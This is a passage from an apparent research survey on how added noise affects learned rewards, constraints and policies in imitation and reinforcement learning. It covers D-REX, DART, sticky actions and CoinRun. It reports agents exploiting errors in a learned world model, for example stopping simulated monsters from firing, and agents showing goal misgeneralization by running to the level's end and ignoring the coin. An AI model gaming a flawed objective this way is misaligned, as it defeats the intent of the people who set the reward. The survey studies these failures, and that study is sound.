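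Freire and colleagues tried using 5, 50 and 500 random numbers (L), with 24 random seeds each, and the average return was highest at 50. Results varied widely between seeds at L = 5 and were consistent at L = 500, where even the best runs were mediocre. The average was higher at 50 than at 5 because the extra noise prevented enough bad runs to outweigh the harm it did to good ones.

They suspect that the comparison runs, which come from a policy training on the current reward estimate, were too similar. If the policy settles too soon, the runs stop adding anything new. When the agent first reaches an excellent state, the predicted reward there is arbitrary and probably lower than in a decent state it knows, so the agent learns to avoid the new state and the estimate never improves. A cost map that mistakenly marks half the room as off limits persists in the same way. Adding random numbers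 to the observations makes the agent's behaviour less regular, which brings some of the missing states back into the data.

Unlike the researchers who ran noise sweeps in constraint learning, Freire and colleagues tested their explanation. They added randomness directly to the actions instead of through the observations, making the agent take a random action 10% of the time, but only in the runs they used for comparisons. In all their tasks, returns were similar to those of the original method or substantially better, and they were more stable than with two other remedies. This is good evidence that coverage was the cause, but it doesn't support smoothing, because the random actions changed which states the reward model trained on, not the inputs for each state.

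### Noise only in the discriminator's data

Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, also add noise only to the data for the reward, but in a method that learns from demonstrations. They extend AIRL by training the policy partly to copy the expert's actions directly. This makes the agent resemble the expert very quickly, so the discriminator soon receives few bad actions to learn from and may overfit. They therefore distort the agent's actions before passing them to the discriminator:

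ã_i = a_i + η_i, where η_i has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_i

Here i is the position of an action in the batch of training data. The noise is strongest for the first action in the batch and declines to a minimum for the last. It does not decline during training, so even in the final rounds the actions in each batch range from heavily distorted to almost exact. The environment always executes the original action a_i, so the states the agent visits stay the same. The expert's data are also unchanged.

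Silue and colleagues varied the noise in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. With ten runs per setting, starting each batch at a standard deviation of about 0.9 and ending at about 0.08 worked well, and ending above zero was often better than ending at zero. They published learning curves without exact scores. MountainCar has only two state variables and three actions, and they did not repeat the sweep in a harder task, so it does not test their claim that noise helps "especially in more complex environments".

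It isn't obvious that this noise smooths the reward. AIRL's discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where f is the learned reward and π the policy. Suppose the agent has become identical to the expert, and the actions of both have a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The best D is then 0.5 everywhere, so f = ln π, and an action one standard deviation from the usual one costs 0.5 in reward. Now add noise with standard deviation 0.9 to the agent's actions only, and keep the original π in the formula. The best reward becomes

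f = ln π + ln(p_expert / p_noisy)

and the same action costs about 1. The noise has made the reward almost twice as steep. This agrees with the earlier result that noise on the agent's side alone narrows the objective around the demonstrations. The calculation is only a rough guide to MountainCar, where the actions are discrete, but it suggests that the noise helps by supplying bad examples and not by flattening the function.

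Silue and colleagues examined the finished rewards by training new agents on them. In six standard tasks, these agents did as well as or better than agents trained on AIRL's rewards. In MountainCar, AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing to the right and did not favour coasting anywhere, so an agent could not learn to rock back and forth. The hybrid method's reward had suitable regions for all three actions.

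These comparisons test the whole method, however, as does its most striking result. In two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, an agent trained on the hybrid method's reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per hand against a standard agent trained on the game's payoffs. An agent trained on AIRL's reward lost 693. Professional players consider 50 a sizable margin. Here the hybrid method differed from AIRL both in copying the expert's actions and in adding noise, and Silue and colleagues report no poker result for copying alone, so the noise may have contributed a lot or very little.

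Even the MountainCar sweep leaves some doubt about the reward, because Silue and colleagues don't specify whether their noise curves measure the policy or a new agent trained on the finished reward. They note that the best amount of copying for the policy may not be the best for the new agent.

### Noise as a source of labels

In a method called D-REX, noise does more than improve the data, because the reward could not be learned without it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first train a policy to copy the expert's actions, which is known as *behavioural cloning*. They then run this clone with increasing amounts of noise in its actions and assume that a run with less noise is better than a run with more. Finally, they fit a reward function to these rankings. If R(i) and R(j) are the total learned rewards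 of two runs, the model gives the probability that run j is better as

e^R(j) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j))

and training raises this probability whenever run j had less noise. An agent then optimizes the learned reward in the usual way.

In the room with the rug, a clone that moves in a random direction half the time will end up on the rug more often than one that rarely moves at random, so the learned reward for being on the rug goes down. The light is the same at every noise level, so it can't help to rank the runs and should receive no weight. Brown and colleagues call this a form of feature selection. A discriminator can't exclude the light this way if it differs between the recordings and the robot's runs. D-REX avoids this problem because both runs in a comparison come from the clone.

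The rankings also narrow down which rewards are possible. Brown and colleagues prove that each random comparison halves the set of candidate rewards on average, so seven are enough to eliminate 99% of it. They acknowledge that comparisons can't be drawn at random in practice. Comparisons made with noise probably repeat much of the same information, so more than seven will be needed. Brown and colleagues also describe the noise as an easy substitute for demonstrations under different dynamics, which narrow down the reward too.

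In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, agents trained this way could do significantly better than the demonstrator, which is difficult for methods that try to match the demonstrator's behaviour. But the method depends on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. It could also fail in the room. If the clone tends to get stuck in a corner, a few random moves will free it, and D-REX would then rank the stuck run above the successful one.

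Random commands also make the steering jerky, so jerkiness predicts the ranking as well as contact with the rug does. A reward function that penalizes only jerky steering could rank most runs correctly without penalizing a smooth driver for crossing the rug. D-REX removes features unrelated to the noise, which may differ from the features unrelated to the task.

### Noise that teaches recovery

Noise in demonstrations can improve a policy even if no reward is learned. A robot that clones a person's steering will make small errors that take it to places where the person never drove. The recordings contain no correct action for these places, so the errors grow. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the supervisor's commands during the demonstration. The supervisor has to correct the resulting errors, and the robot learns from the corrections.

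When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, this method performed 62% better on average than ordinary cloning. The disturbances can be mild, and for a simulated humanoid they reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5%. DAgger instead lets the half-trained robot act and asks the supervisor what it should have done. The policies it ran during training received 80% less reward than the supervisor.

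DART adjusts the noise until the disturbed supervisor makes errors similar to those of the trained robot. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), this minimizes an upper bound on the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the robot will encounter:

mismatch ≤ T × √(½ × KL(robot's trajectories ‖ disturbed supervisor's trajectories))

T is the number of steps, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the robot's errors at one step have a normal distribution with standard deviation e and the noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence for that step is

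ln(σ/e) + e²/(2σ²) − ½

This is zero when σ = e, 0.32 when the noise is twice as large as the robot's errors, 0.81 when it is half as large, and infinite without noise. Moderate noise is therefore best here too. More demonstrations make the robot's errors smaller and so lower the best noise level. Smoothing and planning with random actions would also produce this shift, and with DART there is no objective that the noise could have improved.

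In some systems, noise of this kind is important. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, considers dynamics that amplify deviations. If each step makes a deviation 10% larger, an error of 1 millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

The 2025 paper proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid such exponential growth if it learns only from an expert's undisturbed runs. It proposes adding noise when executing the expert's commands in some demonstrations, then training on the noisy and undisturbed demonstrations together.

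Recordings like these would also change a reward or constraint fitted to them. They would show that the floor beside the usual route is harmless, which should make a learned constraint less strict. But a disturbed supervisor may also occasionally slide onto the rug, which lowers the rug's learned cost. The expert's slips probably had a similar effect in the grid world of Gaurav and colleagues.

### Noise in the reward signal

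Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, found that noise hurt when it reached the policy through its reward, whereas most of the noise added on purpose in the examples so far has helped. Their agents get rewards from a discriminator that is still learning. In one task, the agent moves a small window over a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit, and a classifier guesses the digit from what the window has covered. The agent gets more reward when the classifier gives the correct digit a higher probability. There is no expert, but the setup resembles adversarial imitation learning because the policy and the source of its reward train together.

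An untrained classifier gives inaccurate probabilities, so the agent learns from a noisy reward. A poor agent also collects uninformative views, which slows the classifier's learning. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with one already trained in an earlier run, and the agent learned faster and reached higher accuracy. They call this swap "reward hacking", a term that usually means exploiting flaws in a reward. The trained classifier's rewards are more informative as well as less noisy, so the swap doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

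Their second experiment comes closer to doing so. The usual reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability q. An error in q changes this reward by roughly the error divided by q, so an error of 0.05 changes it by about 0.25 when q is 0.2 and by about 0.06 when q is 0.9. Errors therefore affect the reward most at the beginning, when the classifier is unsure. Li and colleagues instead used q itself, minus the probability of guessing correctly by chance, and set negative values to zero. This made training faster and more stable in all three tasks. When the classifier was already trained, the two rewards worked about equally well, which suggests that the new one helped by reducing noise.

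The noise here is estimation error, which Li and colleagues did not add to the environment. Its effect in imitation learning depends on the reward formula. Zhan and colleagues use ln D − ln(1 − D), which a small error in D changes by roughly that error divided by D(1 − D). An error of 0.01 changes this reward by about 0.21 when D is 0.05, but by about 0.04 when D is 0.5. Environmental noise that makes the expert's and the agent's data overlap keeps D away from 0 and 1, so it could make the reward less sensitive to such errors.

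Random transitions can also add noise to the reward directly. AIRL's reward often includes a shaping term that depends on the next state, so the same action in the same state can receive different rewards. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by training a model of the transitions and averaging the shaping term over its predictions. In the noisy half-cheetah task, returns generally rose as they enlarged the model and its errors shrank.

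### Which training data the noise reached

The results are easier to compare after separating the data that train the objective from the experience that trains the policy.

| Noise | In the objective's data | In the policy's training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions (Zhan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Lower returns, but usually a higher share of the expert's |
| Control noise only after learning the cost (Xu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Usually lower returns |
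| Control noise throughout (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Better than adding noise afterwards in 24 of 36 cases |
| Meaningless observations (Freire and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Highest average return at the middle level |
| Random actions in compared runs (Freire and colleagues) | Yes | No | Similar or better returns, more stable |
| Distorted actions for the discriminator (Silue and colleagues) | Yes | No | Better learning in MountainCar |
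| Noisy runs of a clone (Brown and colleagues) | Yes | No | Agents could outperform the demonstrator |
| Disturbed demonstrations (Laskey and colleagues) | No objective | Yes | Better grasping |
| Errors in the reward (Li and colleagues) | No | Yes | Slower and less stable training |

Noise that reached only the objective's data helped in all three cases. This partly reflects selection, since researchers who build noise into a method publish the version that works. Noise that reached only the policy usually did harm, except in DART, where the policy also received the supervisor's corrections.

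In a random environment, the same noise affects both the learned objective and the agent that trains and acts on it. The agent's return then reflects any improvement in the objective as well as the harm from learning and acting under noise. The harm can easily be larger, as it probably was in the grid world of Gaurav and colleagues. We therefore can't tell from the returns reported by Zhan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues whether their learned rewards got better or worse.

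## Reinforcement learning with a given reward: train-and-test experiments

Giving the agent a fixed reward can separate the noise's effect on the agent from its effect on the objective. Noise can't change the objective then, so it must affect the score through something else that training fits to data. This may be the policy, the value function (an estimate of the future reward from each state) or a learned model of the environment.

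This evidence is indirect for learned objectives. Noise may stop a policy from memorizing a video game without stopping a cost map fitted to thirty recordings from memorizing those recordings. The evidence is still relevant because policies and learned objectives are often similar neural networks, and noise changes which states both of them train on. A learned model of the environment is more like a learned cost than a policy is, because it is also a function fitted to limited data, and the agent searches for behaviour that does well according to it, even where it is wrong.

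### Memorized action sequences

Atari 2600 games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. The original console had no source of randomness, so a game always begins in the same state and the same joystick commands always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of commands without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried in a tree and mostly replays the best one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

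Their remedy, *sticky actions*, makes the environment repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at every time step instead of executing the new one. If a memorized sequence switches actions 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning methods, Sarsa(λ) and DQN, for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. Sarsa(λ) estimates values from hand-designed features of the screen, and DQN estimates them with a neural network. The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes, and each arrow goes from the score without sticky actions to the score with them.

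| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost more than 60% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Sticky actions therefore defeat a program that relies on exact repetition. They did not improve the learning methods, since DQN's two small gains are within the spread between runs.

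All these agents trained and played under the same conditions, so the scores don't show how a policy trained with sticky actions would do in the original game. Machado and colleagues also reproduce an older experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that changed the conditions between training and testing. Agents trained with random disturbances did worse in the deterministic games than agents that had memorized those games, but coped better with several kinds of noise.

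The type of randomness matters too. A random starting state leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so programs like the Brute still do well. Random actions can be too harsh. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send them over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can send a neutral command before it reaches the edge, so the dangerous move probably won't continue.

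Little of this applies directly to a discriminator that scores one state and action at a time, because it can't memorize a sequence of commands. But it can still memorize individual states, as it did with the coloured blocks, which doesn't require exact repetition.

### Memorization that survives noise

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether randomness stops neural networks from memorizing. Their agents move around grid mazes that each contain two objects worth 1 point, two worth −1, and a fifth worth 0.1 that ends the episode, so the best possible score is 2.1. A number determines the layout of each maze, which makes it easy to train on one set of mazes and test on another.

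In the simplest version, an open room of 9 × 9 cells, the best agents scored 2.1 in training regardless of the number of mazes. But on new mazes, they scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, keeping the result fixed for each maze, so that agents could learn nothing general about the objects. With 1,000 such mazes, the agents still scored 2.0 in training, but −0.1 on new mazes with the normal rewards.

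Sticky actions and random starting positions during training slightly raised test scores in the open room, but the agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. In larger rooms with obstacles, the two kinds of noise together made it harder to memorize many random mazes. In mazes with tunnels, test scores improved, but the agents still overfit seriously.

Noise was also a poor way to detect memorization. The researchers trained agents without noise, then tested them on the same mazes with noise added. Agents that did badly on new mazes still got high scores in this test.

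An agent trained on only ten mazes shows how this can happen. When a sticky action pushed it one cell off its route, it returned to the route and continued. It had probably visited that cell during training, when its policy was partly random. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues compare its memory to a "soft" lookup table. When they started it far from its usual position in the same maze, it wandered for the whole episode and achieved nothing. Agents trained on many mazes with random rewards could cope even with a distant start, because they had learned to navigate and had memorized only which objects to collect. The researchers chose these examples by hand, but the average scores support them.

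A learned cost could likewise overfit in a way that survives noise. Small slips spread the data around each recorded track, and a network that has memorized the tracks can assign similar costs to points a few centimetres to either side. The noise then makes the cost map smoother without correcting it, and more runs on the same slippery floor won't reveal the error.

Variety between episodes was more effective. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all the randomness in a simulator comes from its random seed, so an agent trained on a fixed seed eventually sees all the variation it can produce. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. About ten seeds were enough for a simple swinging task, and five for a robot arm that throws a ball into a box. When the arm had to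 throw the ball into a specified box out of five, 100 seeds were too few.

They also corrupted the reward by dividing the states into three regions and, with a certain probability, multiplying the reward in a region by a random factor between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. In a pole-balancing task, an agent with one seed learned the corrupted reward. With 100 seeds, agents learned the true reward unless every region was corrupted, in which case the reward was zero on average.

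Errors in a reward thus did less harm when they differed from episode to episode. A learned cost map, however, usually has the same errors in every episode. Slippery floors change the robot's path but not the map, so they can't average out its errors while the robot trains.

### Random actions on a limited set of levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer benefit from noise. Their game, CoinRun, generates each level from a random number. The agent starts at the far left and gets a reward only if it reaches a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. Without added noise, agents had to train on thousands of levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

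| Levels available for training | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% |

Cobbe and colleagues then added randomness to training on 500 levels in two ways. In some runs, the environment occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one. In others, the agent received a larger bonus for acting unpredictably. Both changes improved results on new levels by similar amounts, and by more than the standard regularizers in the study, such as penalizing large network weights or covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the noisy agents trained for 512 million steps and those with the weight penalty trained for 256 million.

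Only one of the two changes made the environment more random, so the benefit probably didn't depend on random transitions. Both made the agent's behaviour more varied, which suggests that the benefit came from covering more states. In the causal-entropy study of constraint learning, a moderate bonus for unpredictable behaviour also reduced violations in an environment without noise. Cobbe and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in environments that are already very random.

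Their results conflict less with those of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. Noise improved test scores in both studies. The most striking failures in the Zhang study occurred in mazes with random rewards, where memorizing was the only way to score well. All CoinRun levels follow the same rules, so when noise makes memorizing harder, the agent can learn those rules instead. A discriminator should also need something else to learn. When noise hides the light and the walking pace, the discriminator will learn about the rug only if the rug still separates the recordings from the robot's runs.

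Later studies found further limits. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), an agent had to solve mazes while seeing only its own location. It had almost no visual details to memorize, yet it memorized its training paths and never did better on new mazes than the untrained policy. Methods that make a policy ignore irrelevant details had worked well in games where only the colours changed, but they didn't help in mazes, so a regularizer has to suit the kind of overfitting.

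Changing what an agent trains on can also backfire. In *DRED* (2024), an adaptive rule made agents practise some levels more often than others. In one game, Miner, this kept their scores on new levels from improving even when the researchers added training levels. Noise similarly shifts the distribution of training states, so extra coverage of some states may reduce practice on the ones that matter.

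### Training without noise for a noisy test

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared two agents in the same noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in the original version without noise. In many cases the agent trained without noise did better, which the researchers liken to practising tennis indoors before an outdoor match.

They rebuilt PacMan, Pong and Breakout on small grids, so that they could list every state and calculate the whole transition function. To create a noisy version of a game with N states, they add a random number δ to each entry and rescale the result:

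P_noisy(s′ | s, a) = (N · P(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′)) / (N + Σδ)

Before each game, they draw the values of δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and a scale of 0.1 or 0.5. If the scale is a standard deviation and negative probabilities count as zero, about 4% of moves at a scale of 0.1 and 17% at 0.5 lead to a state that the original rules would not allow. That state could be anywhere in the game, so this noise is more disruptive than a slip into a neighbouring cell. It also resembles domain randomization, because the altered rules stay fixed throughout each game.

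The study covers 60 variants of the three games, with different grids, noise levels and opponents. Most results are averages over 500 agents, each of which learned a table of values over 1,000 episodes. The agents trained without noise did better in examples from all three games and at both noise levels. They also did better when the noisy game was a version of PacMan with teleporting ghosts. A smaller test in PacMan, with 50 DQN agents per result, gave consistent findings. The differences are statistically significant, but with 500 agents even very small differences would be. The researchers present them mainly as learning curves.

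In other variants, training in the noisy game was better after all. Bono and colleagues explain this by exploration. They counted the combinations of state and action that only one of the two agents had tried, and found more of them on average where the agent trained with noise had won. The other agent had presumably never practised in some of the states it met during the test. (They also report a correlation of 0.43 in PacMan between this count and the lead of the agent trained without noise. By their definitions this would mean the opposite, so one of the signs is probably reversed.)

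Similar exploration explains why training without noise need not hurt, but not why it helps. With unlimited training and a suitable learning rate, the agent trained in the noisy game would find the best policy for that game, and no other agent could beat it on average, so the advantage of training without noise must come from easier learning.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The agents correct their value estimates by 5% of the error at each update, so an estimate never settles completely. If 4% of moves change the later score by 500 points, the standard deviation of the outcome is about 98 points, and the estimate keeps fluctuating by

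98 × √(0.05 / 1.95) ≈ 16 points

A food pellet is worth 20, so errors of this size could easily make an agent prefer the wrong move. If this explanation is correct, lowering the learning rate over a longer training period should shrink the advantage.

These agents also had no fixed training set to memorize, unlike agents trained on CoinRun's 500 levels. The game generated as many random transitions as they needed, so the noise had little overfitting to prevent and mostly made learning harder.

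For learned objectives, this suggests fitting the objective with noise and then training the final policy without it. In the grid world of Gaurav and colleagues, the learned constraint was most accurate at a slip probability of 0.1, but the agent's behaviour was closest to the expert's without slips. Training without noise can raise the final policy's score by itself, so a good score would not prove that noise had improved the objective.

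### Noise added to a correct reward

Noise in the reward can raise an agent's score even though it contains no information about the task. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add zero-mean noise to each reward and gradually reduce it during training. They show that one training step on noisy targets makes a network's outputs more varied without changing their expected value, and argue that this leads the agent to try more kinds of behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, two common learning methods consistently did better with this noise, whether rewards were frequent or rare.

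Li and colleagues found the opposite when the noise came from a discriminator that was still learning. One possible reason is that the noise Ma and colleagues studied averages out, while an untrained discriminator can keep repeating the same mistake. If random transitions make a learned reward fluctuate and the agent therefore explores more, its score may improve even though the reward's average accuracy is unchanged.

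### Exploiting a learned world model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's simulation of a level of the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs from the other side of a room, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The researchers first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network outputs a probability distribution, so the simulation draws a random sample from it at every step. A small controller with 1,088 parameters trained in this simulation and then played the real game.

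In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent also had access to the network's internal state, which made such flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network". An agent could search for gaps in a learned cost map in the same way.

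Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation more random by raising a sampling parameter called the *temperature*. The usual formula divides the log-odds of an event by the temperature, so unlikely events become rarer at temperatures below 1 and more common at temperatures above 1. The second column below shows how the temperature changes the probability of an event that starts at 10%, and the other two columns show average survival times with standard deviations.

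| Temperature | A 10% event becomes | Simulated game | Real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | practically 0% | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 1.2% | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 10% | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 13% | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 16% | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fire. The agent therefore gets an almost perfect score without learning to dodge, and in the real game it does slightly worse than random play, which survives for 210 steps. At 1.30, the simulation is so difficult that the agent learns less, although it takes fewer risks and its results vary less. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, states that agents that do well at higher temperatures generally do better in the normal setting, but the table supports this only up to 1.15.

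Most of the improvement came from restoring randomness that the network had learned from the data, rather than from adding noise. At a temperature of 1, the simulation is as random as the network's own predictions, and raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 accounts for 675 of the 899 steps gained in the real game. Raising it further to 1.15 does add noise, and gained another 224 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber seem to have trained only one controller at each temperature, so part of this 224-step gain may be luck.

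The prediction network was the same at every temperature. The noise made its errors harder to exploit without correcting them, and it could do the same for a flawed cost map. Suppose the learned map has a gap 4 cm wide across the rug, and the robot needs ten steps to drive through it. If the robot aims for the middle but ends each step a random distance away, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, its chance of staying inside the gap is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. On a slippery floor, it will learn to drive around the rug, and its violation rate will fall. The gap is still in the map, however, and a robot with better wheels could drive through it.

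### Random actions in planning

Agents that plan in an inaccurate model can exploit its errors in the same way, and Arumugam and colleagues found that a moderate share of random actions in the model reduces the resulting loss in the true environment. They used 1,000 data sets of each size, with each state-action pair appearing 2.5 times on average in the smallest and 25 times in the largest. They varied the probability ε of a random action from 0 to 1, and the loss followed a U-shaped curve that was lowest at intermediate values.

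Lowering the discount factor without adding noise produced almost the mirror image of this curve. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may act like a lower discount factor, because they make distant states less predictable and so give them less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the weight of a reward that depends on an uninterrupted plan is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 at each step, so the agent effectively plans about nine steps ahead instead of 100. Any benefit from this shorter horizon would not depend on smoothing or coverage.

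They also derive a limit on how much value an agent can lose by planning with random actions:

loss ≤ R_max · ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε)))

Here R_max is the largest reward per step. If it is 1, the limit for the same values of γ and ε is about 92, while the highest possible total is 100. The formula helps explain why too much noise is harmful, but it is too loose to predict the best amount.

In another experiment, they limited the size of the policy network. They trained a model of a spacecraft landing task on 40,000 episodes, then used the model to train policies with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies kept improving in the model, but beyond about 250 units their results in the actual task got worse.

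Researchers in constraint learning could use these alternatives to check whether noise has improved a learned cost. They would train new policies on a cost learned without noise, some with a lower discount factor and others with a smaller network. If either change reduced violations as much as environmental noise did, the drop in violations under noise would not be good evidence of a more accurate cost.

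## Domain randomization and the goal that is learned

Slips carry the robot to new places but don't change the room. If the rug lay beside the window in all thirty recordings, a cost map that forbids the area beside the window explains the recordings as well as one that forbids the rug, however slippery the floor is. Domain randomization changes the room between episodes, and moving the rug in this way would separate the two explanations.

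### One draw per episode

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call one complete setting of the environment's parameters a level, θ. A designer chooses a distribution Λ over levels, and training then repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of levels from Λ, for example rooms with different friction, furniture and rug positions.
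2. Let the agent act in each of them, keeping the parameters fixed until the episode ends.
3. Update the policy on all of this experience together.
4. Draw new levels and start again.

The agent maximizes its average return over levels:

V(π; Λ) = E_θ∼Λ[ V(π; θ) ]

V(π; θ) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in level θ. Each level is a Markov decision process with its own transition function, whereas with transition noise the agent faces a single process whose transitions are random.

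The difference matters because an agent can adapt to a draw that lasts. Random sideways slides of 2 cm per step leave the robot about 20 cm off course after 100 steps, while a crooked wheel that pulls it 2 cm to the same side each step leaves it 2 metres off. But the robot can measure the pull within a few steps and steer against it, whereas it can't predict the next random slide from past ones. To adapt, it has to observe the parameter or remember its recent steps. If it can do neither, it needs one behaviour that works tolerably across the whole range.

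Domain randomization affects a learned objective mainly by changing which features occur together. If a person detours around a rug beside a window, a learner might attach the cost to the window instead of the rug. Transition noise scatters the data around each path, which slightly blurs the rug's edge but leaves the rug beside the window. Domain randomization can move the rug to a corner and leave bare floor beside the window, and a cost attached to the window then no longer explains the person's detours.

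This works only if the demonstrations vary too. Randomizing only the robot's rooms can add a spurious feature. Suppose the rug's position varies between the rooms where the robot trains, but the person recorded every demonstration with the rug beside the window. The discriminator can then identify the person's runs by the position of the rug, just as the discriminator in the experiment by Żołna and colleagues identified human demonstrations by the positions of the coloured blocks.

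### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this effect uses CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues had put the coin at the far right of every level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

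The reward was correct throughout, so "goal" here describes what the policy does, not a fitted reward or cost. But training also produced a value function from the same data, and this is a fitted function much like a learned reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its output on 950 images and found that it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no discernible difference.

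The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value function rated the spot just in front of the wall more highly. An agent's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to what a function trained alongside it has learned, which is a problem for every study that judges a learned constraint by that behaviour.

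Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a larger share of the levels for each one. Random coins in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and larger shares reduced it further. That 2% was 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, so the agents still had plenty of examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins placed randomly within the rightmost 20% of the level could also collect coins elsewhere.

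These failure rates are hard to judge without a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports a similar comparison. An agent trained with the coin always at the end got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% figure would suggest that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin. A constraint violation rate needs the same kind of baseline, from an equally skilled agent that ignores the constraint.

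A little variation in training did not always keep agents from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged this region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

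### Why rare exceptions can go unnoticed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why an agent can ignore exceptions that it has seen. They call a level *distinguishing* if the best behaviour for the substitute goal can be clearly worse under the true one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale returns so that they lie between 0 and 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so

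average loss in training ≤ α

Real training stops short of the optimum. If it accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept the agent with the wrong goal. With α = 1% and ε = 2%, an agent that runs to the corner and always misses cheese elsewhere can score within 0.01 of the best possible average, but it might score 0 if it were used only in distinguishing levels.

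The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which goal the network learns more easily, so the researchers tested this in three maze games. Distinguishing levels made up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of training.

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is usually in the top left corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese and a dish usually share a random cell, and touching either ends the episode.
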